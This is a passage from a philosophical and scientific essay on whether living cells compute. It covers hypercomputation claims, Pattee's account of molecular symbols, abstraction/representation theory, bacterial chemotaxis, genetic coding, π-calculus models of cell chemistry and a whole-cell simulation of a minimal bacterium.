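A cell also differs from a Turing machine in doing many things at once. In *Biocomputation* (2024), Ángel Goñi-Moreno compares DNA to a tape with many heads. The heads are enzymes, which slide along the tape in both directions, work independently, and sometimes drop off, drift through the cell and land somewhere else. He wants new models of computation that suit living matter, though he concedes that no practical system has yet gone beyond Turing machines.

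A Turing machine has only one head, but it can simulate many parts acting at once by updating them in turn. To imitate a thousand enzymes, it can record the position and state of each, then work out what each will do next before moving on to the next moment. Ordinary computers run von Neumann's grid this way, although all its squares change together. *Practical intractability* (Nayebi, 2012) describes a more general result, proved by the logician Robin Gandy, about machines that work in definite steps with any number of parts active at once. Gandy showed that such machines compute only what a Turing machine can, assuming, roughly, that their parts cannot be indefinitely small and that no influence travels faster than light. Updating the parts in turn gives the same answers, though it may be hopelessly slow, which would matter a great deal to a cell.

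Noise is harder to dismiss, because organisms benefit from it. Delvigne, Fedorec and Garza cite a bacterium that swims in straight runs with random turns between them. It lengthens its runs while conditions improve and shortens them when they worsen, so it tends to reach better conditions.

Chance makes this search simple, but it does not let the bacterium compute anything a Turing machine can't. Suppose a machine tosses coins as it works and gives the right answer more than half the time. A Turing machine can follow both outcomes of every toss, add up the probabilities of the runs that lead to each answer, and stop when one total passes a half. Karel de Leeuw and colleagues proved in the 1950s that a random element does not let a machine compute any new functions, provided that the probability of each outcome is a computable number.

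A living cell also never stops to deliver a final answer. The computer scientist Peter Wegner argued that Turing machines cannot capture computing that includes interaction with the surroundings. *Beyond Turing Machines* (Ammon, 2009) quotes Prasse and Rittgen's reply that Wegner's interaction machines still compute no function that a Turing machine cannot. Wegner has a point about the style of computing, since a machine that takes one input and returns one output is a poor match for a conversation. But if a cell's response follows by computable rules from everything that has reached it so far, a Turing machine given the same record can compute the response. If the surroundings supplied something uncomputable, the cell's behaviour might be uncomputable too, but the extra power would come from the surroundings.

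One kind of endless process does get past Turing's limit, in a sense. A machine that may revise its answers can determine whether a program will ever halt: it outputs "no" at once, starts running the program, and changes the answer to "yes" if the program stops. Its last answer is always right, but, as Martin Davis pointed out, nobody can tell whether the latest answer is the last. An organism that used this method would have to act on answers that might still change.

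### Does life hypercompute?

Hypercomputation means computing what no Turing machine can. Maldonado and Gómez-Cruz (2012) claim in *Biological Hypercomputation* that life does this. They distinguish classical hypercomputation, which aims to solve problems such as the halting problem, from a non-classical kind that widens the idea of computing. They place life in the second group. Their reasons are that organisms are open to their surroundings and have no sharp boundary with them, that a bacterial colony changes its own hardware as it processes information, and that living things are not trying to find the values of mathematical functions.

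These are real differences between a bacterium and a laptop, but Maldonado and Gómez-Cruz do not name a function that life computes and a Turing machine cannot. They mention protein folding and self-repair as highly complex problems, but a very hard problem can still be computable. They also describe the Turing machine as a device for problems in the class P, which are those that a computer can solve in a time that grows fairly slowly with the size of the input. But a Turing machine has unlimited time, so it is not restricted to those problems. Finally, they appeal to processes whose outcome can be found only by simulating them, but if a computer can simulate such a process, a Turing machine can too.

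*Positive Affirmation of Non-Algorithmic Information Processing* (Maldonado, 2017) proposes that life instead performs "random computation". The theorem about coin tosses is an objection to this proposal. Maldonado also equates computing with metabolising, which he explains as turning one thing into another. A burning candle does that too, so this definition excludes even less than the previous one.

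To prove the strong claim, someone would have to name a function that no Turing machine computes and show that an organism reliably produces its values. Nayebi explains what this would take using a set of tests from the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini. Among other things, a user must be able to read the inputs and outputs, choose which value to ask for, and repeat the process. The function must also be defined independently of what the organism happens to do. A stream of random digits fails all of these tests except the first.

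If bacteria glowed whenever the program written in their DNA would eventually halt, they would be a good candidate for life computing something a Turing machine cannot. Even a thousand correct answers would not settle it, though, since a look-up table can hold any finite list of answers. Biologists would also need a theory of why the bacteria would keep being right.

Such theories usually rely on exact real numbers. A number between 0 and 1 could be defined so that its first binary digit is 1 if the first possible program halts, its second digit is 1 if the second halts, and so on. A concentration with exactly that value would contain the answer to every halting question. But a cell with a million molecules of some substance can distinguish at most about a million levels of it, which is enough for only twenty binary digits. A hundred digits would take about 10<sup>30</sup> molecules, which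 for glucose is nearly 400 tonnes. Random motion would blur the count long before then. Bournez reports that, in general, a computation that has to survive arbitrarily small disturbances has exactly the power of a Turing machine.

Toby Ord defends the possibility of hypercomputers in *Hypercomputation* (2002). He also allows that nature may contain processes that no Turing machine can simulate but that nobody could use to compute any particular uncomputable function. Finding such a process in a cell would show that no Turing machine can fully simulate the cell, which is close to what Rosen believed, but it would not make the cell a hypercomputer.

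### Computing as staying organised

Other authors change the definition of computing instead of asking what life can compute that a Turing machine can't. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, count a system as computing if one can match its behaviour to that of any abstract computing machine, including machines much weaker than Turing's. Their list of natural computers includes the ribosome. But one system usually matches many computations, often infinitely many, so the definition excludes little without limits on which matches count.

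Witte (2026), in *Computation as Organisation*, avoids matching altogether. In her account a system computes as long as it keeps up certain relations among its parts, or restores them after a disturbance. She writes the change from one moment to the next as

R<sub>t+Δt</sub> = Φ(R<sub>t</sub>; G, E)

Here R is the state of the system, G is the set of constraints on what can happen next, E is the flow of energy that maintains those constraints, and Φ is how the state changes. The system computes if the relations that matter, I(R), stay roughly the same from one moment to the next. An error is a failure to preserve these relations, and the computation ends when the organisation collapses.

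Witte's example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that crawls towards certain chemicals. The relation that has to last is between the receptors on the cell's surface and the direction in which it crawls. A difference of only two or three active receptors between one side and the other can be enough to steer it. Where the chemical is so concentrated that nearly all the receptors are active, the difference disappears and the cell loses its direction. In her view, this computation stops at that point, which an experimenter can find by varying the concentration.

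Under this definition, a drop of ink spreading through water does not compute, because it changes without restoring anything. Witte explicitly rejects the view that everything computes. Her test doesn't require anyone to assign symbols to molecules, although she admits that the experimenter's choices affect where one organised system ends and another begins. A candle flame would probably pass, since it draws in wax and air and recovers its shape after a draught. Witte accepts that non-living things can compute, at least briefly.

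The more serious problem is that Witte's standard doesn't count a wrong answer as an error if the system keeps its organisation. A faulty calculator may keep its organisation perfectly while always adding two and two to get five. The thale cress with the fast clock makes no error by this standard either, because it breaks down its starch in the same orderly way every night, even though it runs out of food three hours before dawn.

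## The case that cells compute only where they use symbols

The thale cress with the fast clock can be wrong about the time only if something inside it stands for the time. Some theorists hold that a cell signals or computes only where it uses one thing to stand for another, and that the rest of what it does is ordinary chemistry. Their view excludes the stone and the candle flame, which looser definitions include, but they must explain how a molecule can stand for anything.

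### How a molecule becomes a message

In a talk to developmental biologists, *How Does a Molecule Become a Message?*, the physicist Howard Pattee (1969) asked what distinguishes communication between molecules from the ordinary forces between them. He had no doubt that every molecule in a living cell obeys normal physics and chemistry, so the difference could not lie in some special force.

His answer begins with arbitrary rules, such as the one that makes drivers stop at a red light. A blue light would work just as well under a different rule. A brake pad, however, stops cars by friction, so no change of rule would let a slippery material do its job. Languages and codes are like the traffic light in that many different physical structures could do the same job.

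The simplest message Pattee could think of was "turn on". Even that is a message only if the signal comes from somewhere and there is something for it to turn on. He concluded that a molecule becomes a message only within a larger system of physical constraints, which he called a language; its shape or structure alone is not enough. *How Molecules Became Signs*, a later paper written in his honour, applies the point to DNA, arguing that a sequence of bases is just a molecular structure outside a living cell and is about something only where some process interprets it.

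Pattee also thought that a message has to leave things out. Traffic lights work well because they respond to very little about the traffic, perhaps only the time and which way the cars are going. Communication reduces many complicated interactions to a result as simple as a switch turning on, whereas in physics a simple starting point often leads to a very complicated result.

More than thirty years later, Pattee (2001), in *The Physics of Symbols*, wrote that a symbol system needs a set of separate structures that can be stored unchanged, other structures that interpret them, and an organism in which they have a function. DNA fits this description well. Different sequences of bases have much the same energy, so the laws of physics don't favour one gene over another, just as paper holds "dog" as easily as "god". Enzymes and RNA molecules do the interpreting, and the cell made these earlier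 by reading its own genes. Pattee called this loop semantic closure and thought it was the reason the origin of life is so hard to explain.

Pattee argued that a description of a cell's molecules cannot replace talk of symbols, because a gene's control over the cell disappears from a full account of the cell's atoms. He took this argument from von Neumann's work on measurement. If a cook puts a thermometer in a pan of soup, a physicist could in principle give a correct and complete description of the soup and thermometer as one collection of atoms. But that description would no longer pick out one part as measuring the other, and the physicist would need another instrument to find the starting state of the whole collection.

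This is a good argument that the two descriptions serve different purposes. It is a weaker argument that the symbols exist whether or not anyone describes them, because von Neumann thought the boundary between observer and observed could be placed almost anywhere. Pattee answered that the first such boundary arose with cells, between genes and the bodies they help to build, long before physicists existed.

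He did not conclude that life is a computation. His extreme case of control by symbols is a programmable computer, because its hardware makes the result depend almost entirely on the program. He thought this encouraged people to forget the physics, and that the real puzzle about life is how symbols come to control matter at all. He also doubted that an insect landing on a twig in a gusty wind steers by symbols, because nerve cells would be too slow to apply rules to symbols in time.

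### A diagram with two paths

Pattee's account explains what makes something a symbol, but not when using symbols amounts to computing. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2014), in *When does a physical system compute?*, proposed abstraction/representation theory to settle that question. They developed it with unconventional computers in mind, such as chemical and quantum ones, where people disagree about whether a device is computing or merely reacting. They rejected the idea that everything computes, calling it either false or trivial.

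The theory starts from ordinary science. A stone at the top of a tower is a physical state. A physicist represents it by an abstract state, say a height of 19.6 metres. Two paths now lead to a prediction of how long the stone will take to fall. The physicist can apply the law of falling bodies to the height and get two seconds, or let the stone drop and time it. If the two numbers are close enough, the physicist has a good model of the stone. In symbols, with *p* for the physical state:

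R(H(p)) ≈ C(R(p))

R is the step from a physical state to an abstract one, H is what the stone does, C is the calculation, and ≈ means that the two sides are close enough for the purpose at hand. Mathematicians say such a diagram commutes.

A scientist compares the two paths to test the model. Someone who already trusts the model is computing when they use the physical path instead of the calculation. For example, if air resistance is negligible, a stone dropped from 4.9 × *n* metres lands after √*n* seconds. To find the square root of 4, a person can multiply 4 by 4.9, drop a stone from 19.6 metres and read "2" on a stopwatch. In the theory's terms, turning 4 into a height is encoding, putting a real stone at that height is instantiation, and taking the seconds as a square root is decoding.

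A stone falls the same way for a physicist as for someone who wants a square root, but the second person uses the fall to learn the result of a calculation. This fits Horsman and colleagues' definition, under which people compute physically when they rely on a physical system to predict how an abstract process would turn out.

If computing requires use, there must be a user. The theory calls this user the representational entity, the physical thing for which a state stands for something. Stepney and Kendon (2020), in *The representational entity in physical computing*, add it to the diagram. In their example, a person has two apples in one hand and three in the other and wants to know the total. The person's brain starts in a state that contains the problem. The person then presses the keys of a calculator, the display shows 5, and reading it leaves the brain in a state that contains the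 answer. If the person adds mentally instead, the same brain is both user and computer. The theory requires the user to be physical, but not human or conscious, so in principle a bacterium could also be both.

Stepney and Kendon also distinguish computing from science by what people correct when the two paths disagree. If the stone takes 2.1 seconds, the physicist improves the model, perhaps by allowing for the air. If a calculator gives 11 for 2 + 3, its owner repairs the calculator, or realises that it is displaying numbers in base 4. If a bacterium's chemical signal fails to act on the motor that drives the cell, the bacterial line has to correct this by evolving another signal.

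In *Abstraction/Representation Theory and the Natural Science of Computation*, Horsman, Kendon and Stepney (2018) take the term "representation" from scientific modelling, where it means only a mapping from physical things to abstract ones. They say that representation in this sense does not imply meaning or intention. This makes it easier to find in a bacterium, but also makes the finding less impressive.

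### Swimming, coding and catching light

Nobody can ask a bacterium what its molecules stand for, and a scientist who assigns them a meaning becomes the user without noticing. Horsman, Kendon and colleagues (2017), in *Abstraction and Representation in Living Organisms*, therefore look for the arbitrariness that Pattee described. If a process depends only on a signal, and not on a particular substance, another carrier could have produced the same result. They regard a possible substitute as strong evidence of representation, but not as proof, and they test the idea on three cases.

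The first is chemotaxis, the way bacteria swim towards food. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims using flagella, thin filaments turned like propellers by motors in its surface. Receptors on the surface detect nutrients. When the nutrient level falls, a protein called CheA attaches a phosphate group to another protein, CheY, which drifts through the cell and binds to a motor. If enough CheY binds, the motor reverses and the cell tumbles, then sets off in a random direction. CheA also activates a protein that slowly removes small chemical tags, called methyl groups, from the receptors, which makes them less able to activate CheA. The tags act as a memory of recent conditions, which the cell needs to respond to a change in the nutrient level rather than to the level itself.

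Other species use related machinery differently. *Rhodobacter sphaeroides* swims towards acids such as acetate, whereas *E. coli* responds to sugars and amino acids. In *Bacillus subtilis*, CheY with its phosphate promotes smooth swimming rather than tumbling as in *E. coli*. So nothing about CheY itself makes it a signal to tumble. Horsman and colleagues conclude that CheY carries a signal and that the bacterium is its own representational entity.

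However, they mislabel the signal. Their diagram has CheY carrying the message "Food!" to the motor, but by their own description, the phosphate-bearing CheY of *E. coli* spreads when food is getting scarcer. The mistake doesn't affect the argument from arbitrariness, which needs only a replaceable carrier, but it shows how easily an observer can assign the wrong message to a signal when the signal's user can't correct the observer.

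The genetic code is their clearest case. Several codons often specify the same amino acid, but the better evidence is that codons have changed their meaning. Mitochondria, the small bodies that release energy inside cells, have DNA of their own, and those of vertebrates depart from the standard code:

| Codon | Standard code | Vertebrate mitochondria |
|---|---|---|
| UGA | stop | tryptophan |
| AUA | isoleucine | methionine |
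| AGA and AGG | arginine | stop |

Biologists have also altered the code in the laboratory to include an extra amino acid. Horsman and colleagues point out that, in principle, someone could change all of a cell's transfer RNAs, rewrite its DNA to match, and still get the same proteins. In 1969 Pattee called the experimental evidence for an arbitrary code meagre and noted that a critic could cite the code's universality against him. The reassigned codons largely answer that objection.

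The third case, photosynthesis, does not count as computation on this view. When light strikes a leaf, it creates an exciton, a packet of energy shared among electrons. The exciton passes from molecule to molecule until it reaches a reaction centre, where the plant can store the energy. Physicists found that they could model this movement as a quantum walk, a process that quantum computers can use to find short routes. Some people took this to mean that the exciton computes the shortest path through the leaf. Horsman and colleagues reply that nothing in the leaf uses the path as an answer to anything, and that the physicists supplied the representation. An ordinary leaf only moves energy, though it would be computing if an engineer built it into a larger machine and used the exciton's path to encode a problem.

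They concede that other energy carriers could do the same work, which is a problem for their test, because photosynthesis would pass if a replaceable carrier were enough. So would blood, since people carry oxygen on haemoglobin, which contains iron, and crabs carry it on haemocyanin, which contains copper. It must also matter whether the receiving end needs the thing delivered. A muscle uses up the oxygen, and a reaction centre stores the energy. A bacterium's motor uses CheY only as a sign that something has changed elsewhere in the cell. With that addition, the three verdicts look right.

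The leaf that rations its starch is harder to judge because the molecules involved have not been identified, so nobody can yet say whether other molecules would work equally well.

### How much processing is enough?

So far this is a case for signalling. Abstraction/representation theory counts sending a signal as the simplest kind of computation, with output identical to input, but most people would hesitate to say that a telegraph wire computes. Horsman and colleagues seem to hesitate too. They introduce chemotaxis as "a clear example of computation", but end their discussion of it by saying that nobody has determined how much signal processing a system must do before it computes for itself.

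*E. coli* in effect compares current conditions with those of the recent past, and *Rhodobacter* combines the nutrient level outside the cell with the level inside. Both do more than relay a signal.

Later work makes little use of this. Stepney and Kendon say outright that chemotaxis is computation, but their reason is that the chemicals are arbitrary, which was already the argument for signalling. In their simplified version of the bacterium, food at the front produces one chemical, a pathway turns it into another at the back, and the motor switches on. This version leaves out the memory, the part that looked most like processing.

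A more ambitious attempt, *When does a control system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, April 2026), examines devices that hold something steady, including the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. Two metal balls spin with the engine and swing outwards as it speeds up, which raises a collar and partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows, the balls drop and the valve opens. The philosopher Tim van Gelder had used the governor as an example of a device that regulates without computing. Horsman and colleagues argue instead that the height of the collar represents the engine's speed, and that the mechanism computes the difference between that speed and the desired one. They find computation in every control system, however simple. But they say a toaster on a timer computes nothing while it runs, because it never compares the toast with the colour its owner wants.

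If there is no lower limit, *E. coli* passes easily, since it makes a comparison and acts on the result. But the 2026 paper doesn't work through the example of a living cell, and its account of governors doesn't automatically apply to cells. An engineer chose the speed at which the steam engine should run, and the paper treats the engine as the governor's user only as a proxy for that engineer. A bacterium has no engineer, so the theory still needs something to set the standard that the bacterium's signals can meet or miss. Natural selection is the obvious candidate, and Stepney and Kendon rely on it, but none of these papers explains in detail how it would set that standard.

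Horsman and colleagues have therefore removed the threshold rather than found it. If a bent metal strip in a thermostat computes, so does almost anything in a body that keeps a temperature or a concentration steady, and calling a process computational no longer tells us much about it.

They also argue that a system can contain computation without being a computer, a distinction that matters more for the question about life. A governor's output is a steady engine speed, and we can understand the engine and governor together without treating them as working out an answer. By the same reasoning, a bacterium can compute which way to swim without being a computer, let alone a universal one.

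### A rule that ignores the material

Piccinini, the philosopher whose tests Nayebi applied to hypercomputation, draws a similar line between natural systems that compute and those that don't, but he doesn't require a computing system's states to represent anything. On his mechanistic account, a system computes if it has the function of manipulating states according to a rule that depends only on differences between the states, not on what they are made of. A stomach has a function and works in a regular way, but it doesn't compute because digestion depends on the particular chemistry of food and acid. The planets also move in a regular way, but they don't compute because they have no function.

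His account seems to give the same verdicts on the three cases. The motor's response depends on how much CheY reaches it, and another molecule could do the same job, so the control of swimming is a good candidate for computation. The light-harvesting machinery of a leaf has to deliver energy, so it does not qualify. The ribosome qualifies only in part, as it did under Akhlaghpour's similar definition.

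Because the account depends on function, it can also cover the mistakes that Witte's definition missed. A faulty calculator fails to do what it is for, even if its internal workings are orderly.

Piccinini also doesn't have to decide whether CheY means "food" or "less food". On his account, the little tape machine that adds one for one reader and subtracts one for another performs a single computation, which is to change marks according to a table, whatever numbers the marks stand for. This is an advantage in biology, where no reader assigns the meanings. But he needs a sound account of biological function, and philosophers argue about function almost as much as about meaning. His definition also doesn't clearly settle how much processing is enough for computation, since a wire that passes on a pulse unchanged is following a rule too.

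### Four questions about information

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is more cautious. Her *Biological Computation* (2011) lists four questions that anyone who says a living system computes should be able to answer: how the system represents information, how it reads and writes it, how it processes it, and how the information acquires a function or meaning.

Her main example is a colony of red harvester ants, which the biologist Deborah Gordon studied. The ants forage, patrol, clear out refuse and repair the nest, and they switch jobs as conditions change, although no ant gives orders or sees the whole nest. An ant can tell what job another is doing by touching it and detecting the chemicals on its body, so its encounters are in effect a sample of the colony. If part of the nest collapses, the ants nearby start repairs. Others then meet repair workers more often than usual, and some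 of them change jobs too.

Mitchell answers her questions easily for an ordinary computer and with more difficulty for the ants. Horsman, Kendon and colleagues give an account of chemotaxis that lets us add *E. coli* to the comparison.

| Question | Ordinary computer | Harvester ants | *E. coli* |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does it represent information? | As bits | Partly in how often ants doing different jobs meet | In the amount of CheY that carries a phosphate |
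| How does it read and write it? | The processor fetches it from memory and stores it there | Ants touch one another and detect chemicals | CheA adds the phosphates, and CheY binds to the motor |
| How does it process it? | By logical operations | Each ant compares rates of meeting and may switch jobs | The receptors' methyl tags adjust the response to recent conditions |
| How does it acquire a function? | People interpret the results | The colony gets workers where it needs them | The cell finds more food |

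The table's answers for the bacterium are more specific than those for the ants, and biologists can check each of them by experiment. The last row, on meaning, is weaker. For a computer, the meaning comes from people, but for the ants and the bacterium the table gives only a benefit, which is not obviously a meaning. Mitchell calls meaning a thorny question and expects it to be central to understanding biological computation.

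Mitchell also doubts that existing computer science can describe what such systems do. It is hard to say what function an ant colony computes, or by what algorithm. Universality and programmability are basic to the theory of ordinary computers, but she thinks it is unclear whether they matter in biology at all. So one can accept that ants and bacteria process information without accepting that they are anything like Turing machines.

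### Where the code stops

If cells compute only where they use symbols, how much they compute depends on how far the symbols extend. Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *On the Theoretical Role of "Genetic Coding"*, argues that genes code only for the order of amino acids in a protein, although many people speak as if genes coded for whole organisms, down to their eye colour or temperament.

Godfrey-Smith reaches this limit by returning to the problem that the idea of a code solved. In the first half of the twentieth century, biologists wanted to know how a cell strings amino acids together in the right order. Enzymes could not be the whole answer because they are proteins themselves, so other enzymes would have to put their amino acids in order, and so on without end. The solution was a template made of something other than protein. Since a codon is chemically unlike an amino acid, a rule has to connect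 them. Godfrey-Smith identifies two features that make it reasonable to call this rule a code. A codon specifies the same amino acid whatever codons are next to it, so the cell can read a long message piece by piece. The rule is also largely arbitrary, in that the chemistry of an amino acid does not explain why it goes with its particular codon, although he notes that biologists dispute how far this is true.

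Neither feature is present once the amino acid chain is finished. The chain folds into a shape because its parts attract and repel one another and the water around them, and no arbitrary table assigns shapes to sequences. Godfrey-Smith therefore denies that genes code for a protein's folded shape, let alone for camouflage or cooperation.

He doesn't deny that genes affect such traits. His example is a customer who knows that ordering an extra-large pizza will make the delivery late. The customer causes the delay but hasn't ordered it. Similarly, a gene can contribute to an animal's behaviour through the protein it codes for, without coding for the behaviour. Upbringing and diet can influence behaviour too, but nobody says they code for it. If "codes for" meant only "helps to cause", there would be no reason to reserve the phrase for genes.

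Philosophers have attacked this position from both sides. Philip Kitcher thinks the "genetic code" is a picturesque figure of speech that biology could drop without loss, and Sahotra Sarkar thinks the idea fits less and less well as biologists learn more about complex organisms. Others want to extend the idea of a code well beyond proteins. Godfrey-Smith's restriction is easier to defend than any of these views because it uses the word "code" exactly where there is a table that could have been different.

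This view fits well with Pattee, who thought that folding was the decisive step. Copying and translation treat every sequence alike, as a photocopier treats every page. The differences between sequences take effect only when the protein chain folds, so that one sequence makes an enzyme that digests sugar and another makes a useless tangle. So the cell stops using symbols just where they begin to have their effects. If that is right, DNA is a coded list of parts, which is one more reason not to call it the whole program for an organism.

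## The case that the computation is only in our description

If genes code only for the order of amino acids, most of what a cell does lies outside the code. Some critics conclude that life is not a computation at all. In their view, molecules bind and react, and the computation people see in them comes from the notation for writing down the chemistry.

### Proteins and wrenches

In a September 2025 discussion of Agüera y Arcas's essay on the forum Hacker News, a user called AIPedant proposed a strict definition of computation, meant to separate computing machines from other physical things. Under this definition, a computation turns strings of symbols into other strings of symbols by simple rules. AIPedant argued that life doesn't meet the definition because proteins solve physical problems, and compared a protein to a wrench, which is "not a symbolic solution to the problem of a symbolic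 lug nut".

Piccinini's definition was at first almost as strict. *Computing Mechanisms* (2007) defines a computing mechanism as one whose function is to produce output strings from input strings by a general rule. This excludes analogue computers, slide rules and the leaf that rations its starch. He later broadened his account to include analogue computers. A wrench doesn't compute under either version, because its material matters. A wax copy of the same shape would not turn the nut.

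AIPedant also wrote that DNA is no more computational than the rules by which subatomic particles form elements. This goes too far, even by the strict definition. Copying a gene into messenger RNA turns one string into another by a fixed rule. Translation is a borderline case, because the protein it produces mostly stops serving as a string once it folds, though a few folded proteins carry signals, as CheY does in a swimming bacterium. By the strict definition, then, the cell does some computation, though far less than Agüera y Arcas sees there.

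### Molecules in the π-calculus

Around 2000, researchers at the Weizmann Institute in Israel began to describe cell chemistry in the π-calculus, a process algebra, or formal language for describing many parts that interact at the same time. Robin Milner had developed it for communication networks such as mobile telephone systems, as the Weizmann Institute's *The Pi-Calculus and Related Process Algebras* explains. Each part is a process, and pairs of processes exchange messages over channels. The messages are names of channels, so a process can receive a new channel and then use it, much as a caller can ask a friend for someone's number and then ring it.

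Priami, Regev and colleagues (2001), in *Application of a stochastic name-passing calculus to representation and simulation*, treated each molecule, or working part of a molecule, as a process. Two surfaces that fit together became the two ends of a channel, and a reaction became a message sent over it. One of their examples includes a protein, A, that attaches to another protein, here called T, which helps to switch genes on. Without the other details, four lines describe how the two join and separate:

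- A = bind⟨b⟩.A′ (free A sends the channel b over the channel "bind" and becomes bound A)
- T = bind(x).T′(x) (free T receives a channel over "bind", puts it in the place of x, and becomes bound T)
- A′ = b⟨⟩.A (bound A sends an empty message over b and becomes free)
- T′(x) = x().T (bound T receives an empty message over x and becomes free)

If a free A and a free T are both present, which the vertical bar indicates, the system runs like this:

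A | T → A′ | T′(b) → A | T

The channel b is private to A until A sends it. After the first arrow, A and T share b, which is how the calculus represents two molecules that are stuck together. A message over b then separates them. Because no other molecule has b, A can separate only from the T it is attached to, even among thousands of molecules.

Priami and colleagues also gave each reaction a rate. The rate of binding is a constant times the number of free A's times the number of free T's. Their constant is 0.1, so 20 A's and 30 T's bind at a rate of 0.1 × 20 × 30 = 60 per unit of time. Once one pair has formed, the binding rate falls to 0.1 × 19 × 29 = 55.1, and that pair separates at a rate of 10. Their program picks the next event at random in proportion to these rates, so the chance of another binding is 55.1/65.1, or about 85%. The program then moves simulated time forward by a random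 interval and repeats. The group tested it on several real systems, including the daily clock in cells, and found that its results agreed with published ones.

Some features of this model match nothing in the chemistry. The calculus requires a sender and a receiver, but when two proteins stick together, neither is sending anything. Swapping the roles of A and T would give the same predictions. When two copies of the same protein pair up, the distinction between sender and receiver makes so little sense that Priami and colleagues made each copy able to do either.

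Regev and Shapiro explained the programme to a wider audience in a 2002 *Nature* essay, *Cells as computation*, whose argument is more modest than its title. They defined an abstraction as a mapping from the real world to mathematics that brings out some essential properties and ignores others. Their example of a successful abstraction was treating DNA as a string of four letters. This ignores most of the chemistry but lets biologists store, search and compare genes by computer. Biologists can also extend it, for example by adding a fifth letter for a chemically marked C. Regev and Shapiro wanted an equally useful abstraction for systems of interacting molecules.

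Regev and Shapiro hoped that describing molecules as computations would make talk of biological function more exact. A biologist could write one description of all the molecules in a cell's daily clock and another of a bare oscillator, then check whether the two behave equivalently. If they do, the claim that these molecules work as a clock has a precise meaning. Regev and Shapiro also pointed out that, unlike computers, which exist because people design and build them, molecular systems exist whether or not anyone understands them.

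The 2001 paper assumes in its opening lines that cells process information, before introducing the π-calculus, so this view is not a result of the modelling. But readers can easily mistake features of the notation for features of the cell. The US National Research Council's *Catalyzing Inquiry at the Interface of Computing and Biology* (2005) adapted much of its discussion of "cells as information-processing devices" from the *Nature* essay.

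Okunoye (2008), in *Abstractions for biomolecular computations*, gives an extreme example of a computation that exists only in the description. He counted pairs of bases along a stretch of a virus's DNA and calculated how closely each group of five counts correlated with the next. He wrote 1 where the correlation, positive or negative, was at least 0.5 in size, and 0 otherwise. He then read the digits as a map of routes through a network and described the result as an algorithm encoded in DNA. But he chose the cut-off himself, and nothing in the virus uses the digits. The π-calculus models are much better because they predict how the molecules will behave.

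### A universal language for a simple system

A second reader in the discussion of Agüera y Arcas's essay, who posts as eig, went further, claiming Regev had shown that certain combinations of enzymes "are enough to emulate pi-calculus, and therefore are Turing machines". The argument seems to be that the π-calculus is universal and cells can be described in it, so cells are universal computers.

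The π-calculus is indeed universal. Milner showed how it can express any program in the lambda calculus, Church's system for defining computable functions. But Regev and her colleagues translated molecules into the π-calculus, and eig's conclusion needs the reverse translation. To emulate the π-calculus, a set of molecules would have to carry out any π-calculus program someone gave it.

The four lines above show the mistake in eig's argument. With one A and one T, the system is always either joined or apart, and it switches between the two forever. It can store only one bit, even though the language that describes it is universal. The same lines also describe a sodium ion and a chloride ion pairing and separating in salt water, so if eig's argument worked, all salt water would be a universal computer.

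Translating cells into the π-calculus can only set an upper limit on their computational power. If a model captured everything a cell does, a Turing machine could run the model, so the cell could compute nothing that a Turing machine can't, and it might compute far less.

### A bacterium in a computer

The most detailed simulation of a whole living cell models JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium that the J. Craig Venter Institute stripped down to 493 genes. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulated its entire life cycle in three dimensions, from copying its DNA to dividing into two daughter cells.

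The simulation models the chromosome as a chain of randomly moving beads, each representing ten base pairs. Proteins and RNA molecules move through the cell and react at random, while ordinary equations describe the metabolism. These parts exchange results as the simulation runs, so a shortage of the building blocks of DNA slows the copying of the chromosome. According to ScienceBlog's *Scientists Simulate an Entire Living Cell Growing and Dividing in 4D*, the team ran 50 life cycles, each slightly different, and each took four to six days on two graphics processors. A six-day run takes about eighty times as long as the bacterium's own life cycle.

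The simulation matches many measurements of the real cell. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* reports that the simulated cell cycle was, on average, within two minutes of the real cycle's 105 minutes. Thornburg and colleagues also reproduced the number of ribosomes, the spread of protein numbers from cell to cell, and how long messenger RNA lasts. A growing population contains more DNA from where copying starts than from where it ends, because some cells are always partway through copying. *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes* (Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten, 2026) reports that the ratio of the two was 1.28 in the simulation and about 1.2 in real cells.

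The modellers built some of this agreement into the simulation. They took the speed of DNA copying, 100 base pairs a second, from measurements on related bacteria. Two copying machines work around the circular chromosome in opposite directions, each covering about 272,000 base pairs, so the simulated cell takes 45 minutes to copy its DNA. Images of real cells also constrained how the simulated cell grew. The match in total time is more impressive, because it depends on many processes keeping pace with one another.

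The simulation also does not follow individual atoms. It does not let several ribosomes translate one messenger RNA at once, so it makes too little of some large proteins. The modellers did not know how the bacterium separates its two chromosomes, so they pushed them apart with an invented force. The simulated chromosome also clumped together, whereas in images of real cells it spreads through the whole interior. Biologists do not fully understand the real bacterium either. *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* reports that about 15% of the genes in a closely related minimal bacterium have unknown functions.

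Maytin and colleagues then tried to do without the invented force. Real cells have proteins that pull DNA into loops, and in the new simulations the chromosomes usually came apart by themselves if these proteins could loop enough of the DNA. The measure was

loop coverage = number of proteins × speed × time each stays on the DNA ÷ length of the chromosome

Above a value of about 1, the chromosomes separated, with two exceptions in the runs the researchers tried. But to stop the DNA from clumping, they had to make it three times as thick for part of each cycle, and they suspect this makes up for electrical repulsion missing from the model. They also replaced the metabolism with simple growth curves.

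The simulated chromosome clumped and the real one did not, so the researchers corrected the simulation to match the real one. Their work is therefore science by Stepney and Kendon's test, rather than computing with bacteria.

The simulation is good evidence that an ordinary computer can model the life of a small cell accurately enough to reproduce its main timings. This counts against the view that cells can't be simulated at all, though Rosen's objection that no simulation can capture how an organism is organised needs a separate answer. The simulation doesn't settle whether the cell itself computes, just as a good weather forecast doesn't settle whether the weather does.

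### Strong artificial life

According to ScienceBlog, the simulated cell does not make membranes or physically copy DNA. Most people would therefore say it is not alive. Langton, who had designed a simple self-reproducing pattern, thought this judgment might be a prejudice about materials.

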